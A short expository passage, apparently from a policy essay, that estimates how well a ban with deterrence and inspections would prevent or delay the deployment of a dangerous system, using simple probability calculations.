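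A ban can also discourage people from trying. If fear of punishment deterred eight of the ten groups, only two would try. With a ban that stopped 90 percent of attempts, the chance of a breach would then fall from 65 percent to 19 percent, even with no improvement in inspections.

Even a ban that will eventually fail can delay deployment. With one serious attempt a year and a 90 percent chance of stopping each, the first breach would come after ten years on average. The chance of no breach in the first five years would be 59 percent, and five years might be long enough for researchers to learn how to make such a system safe.
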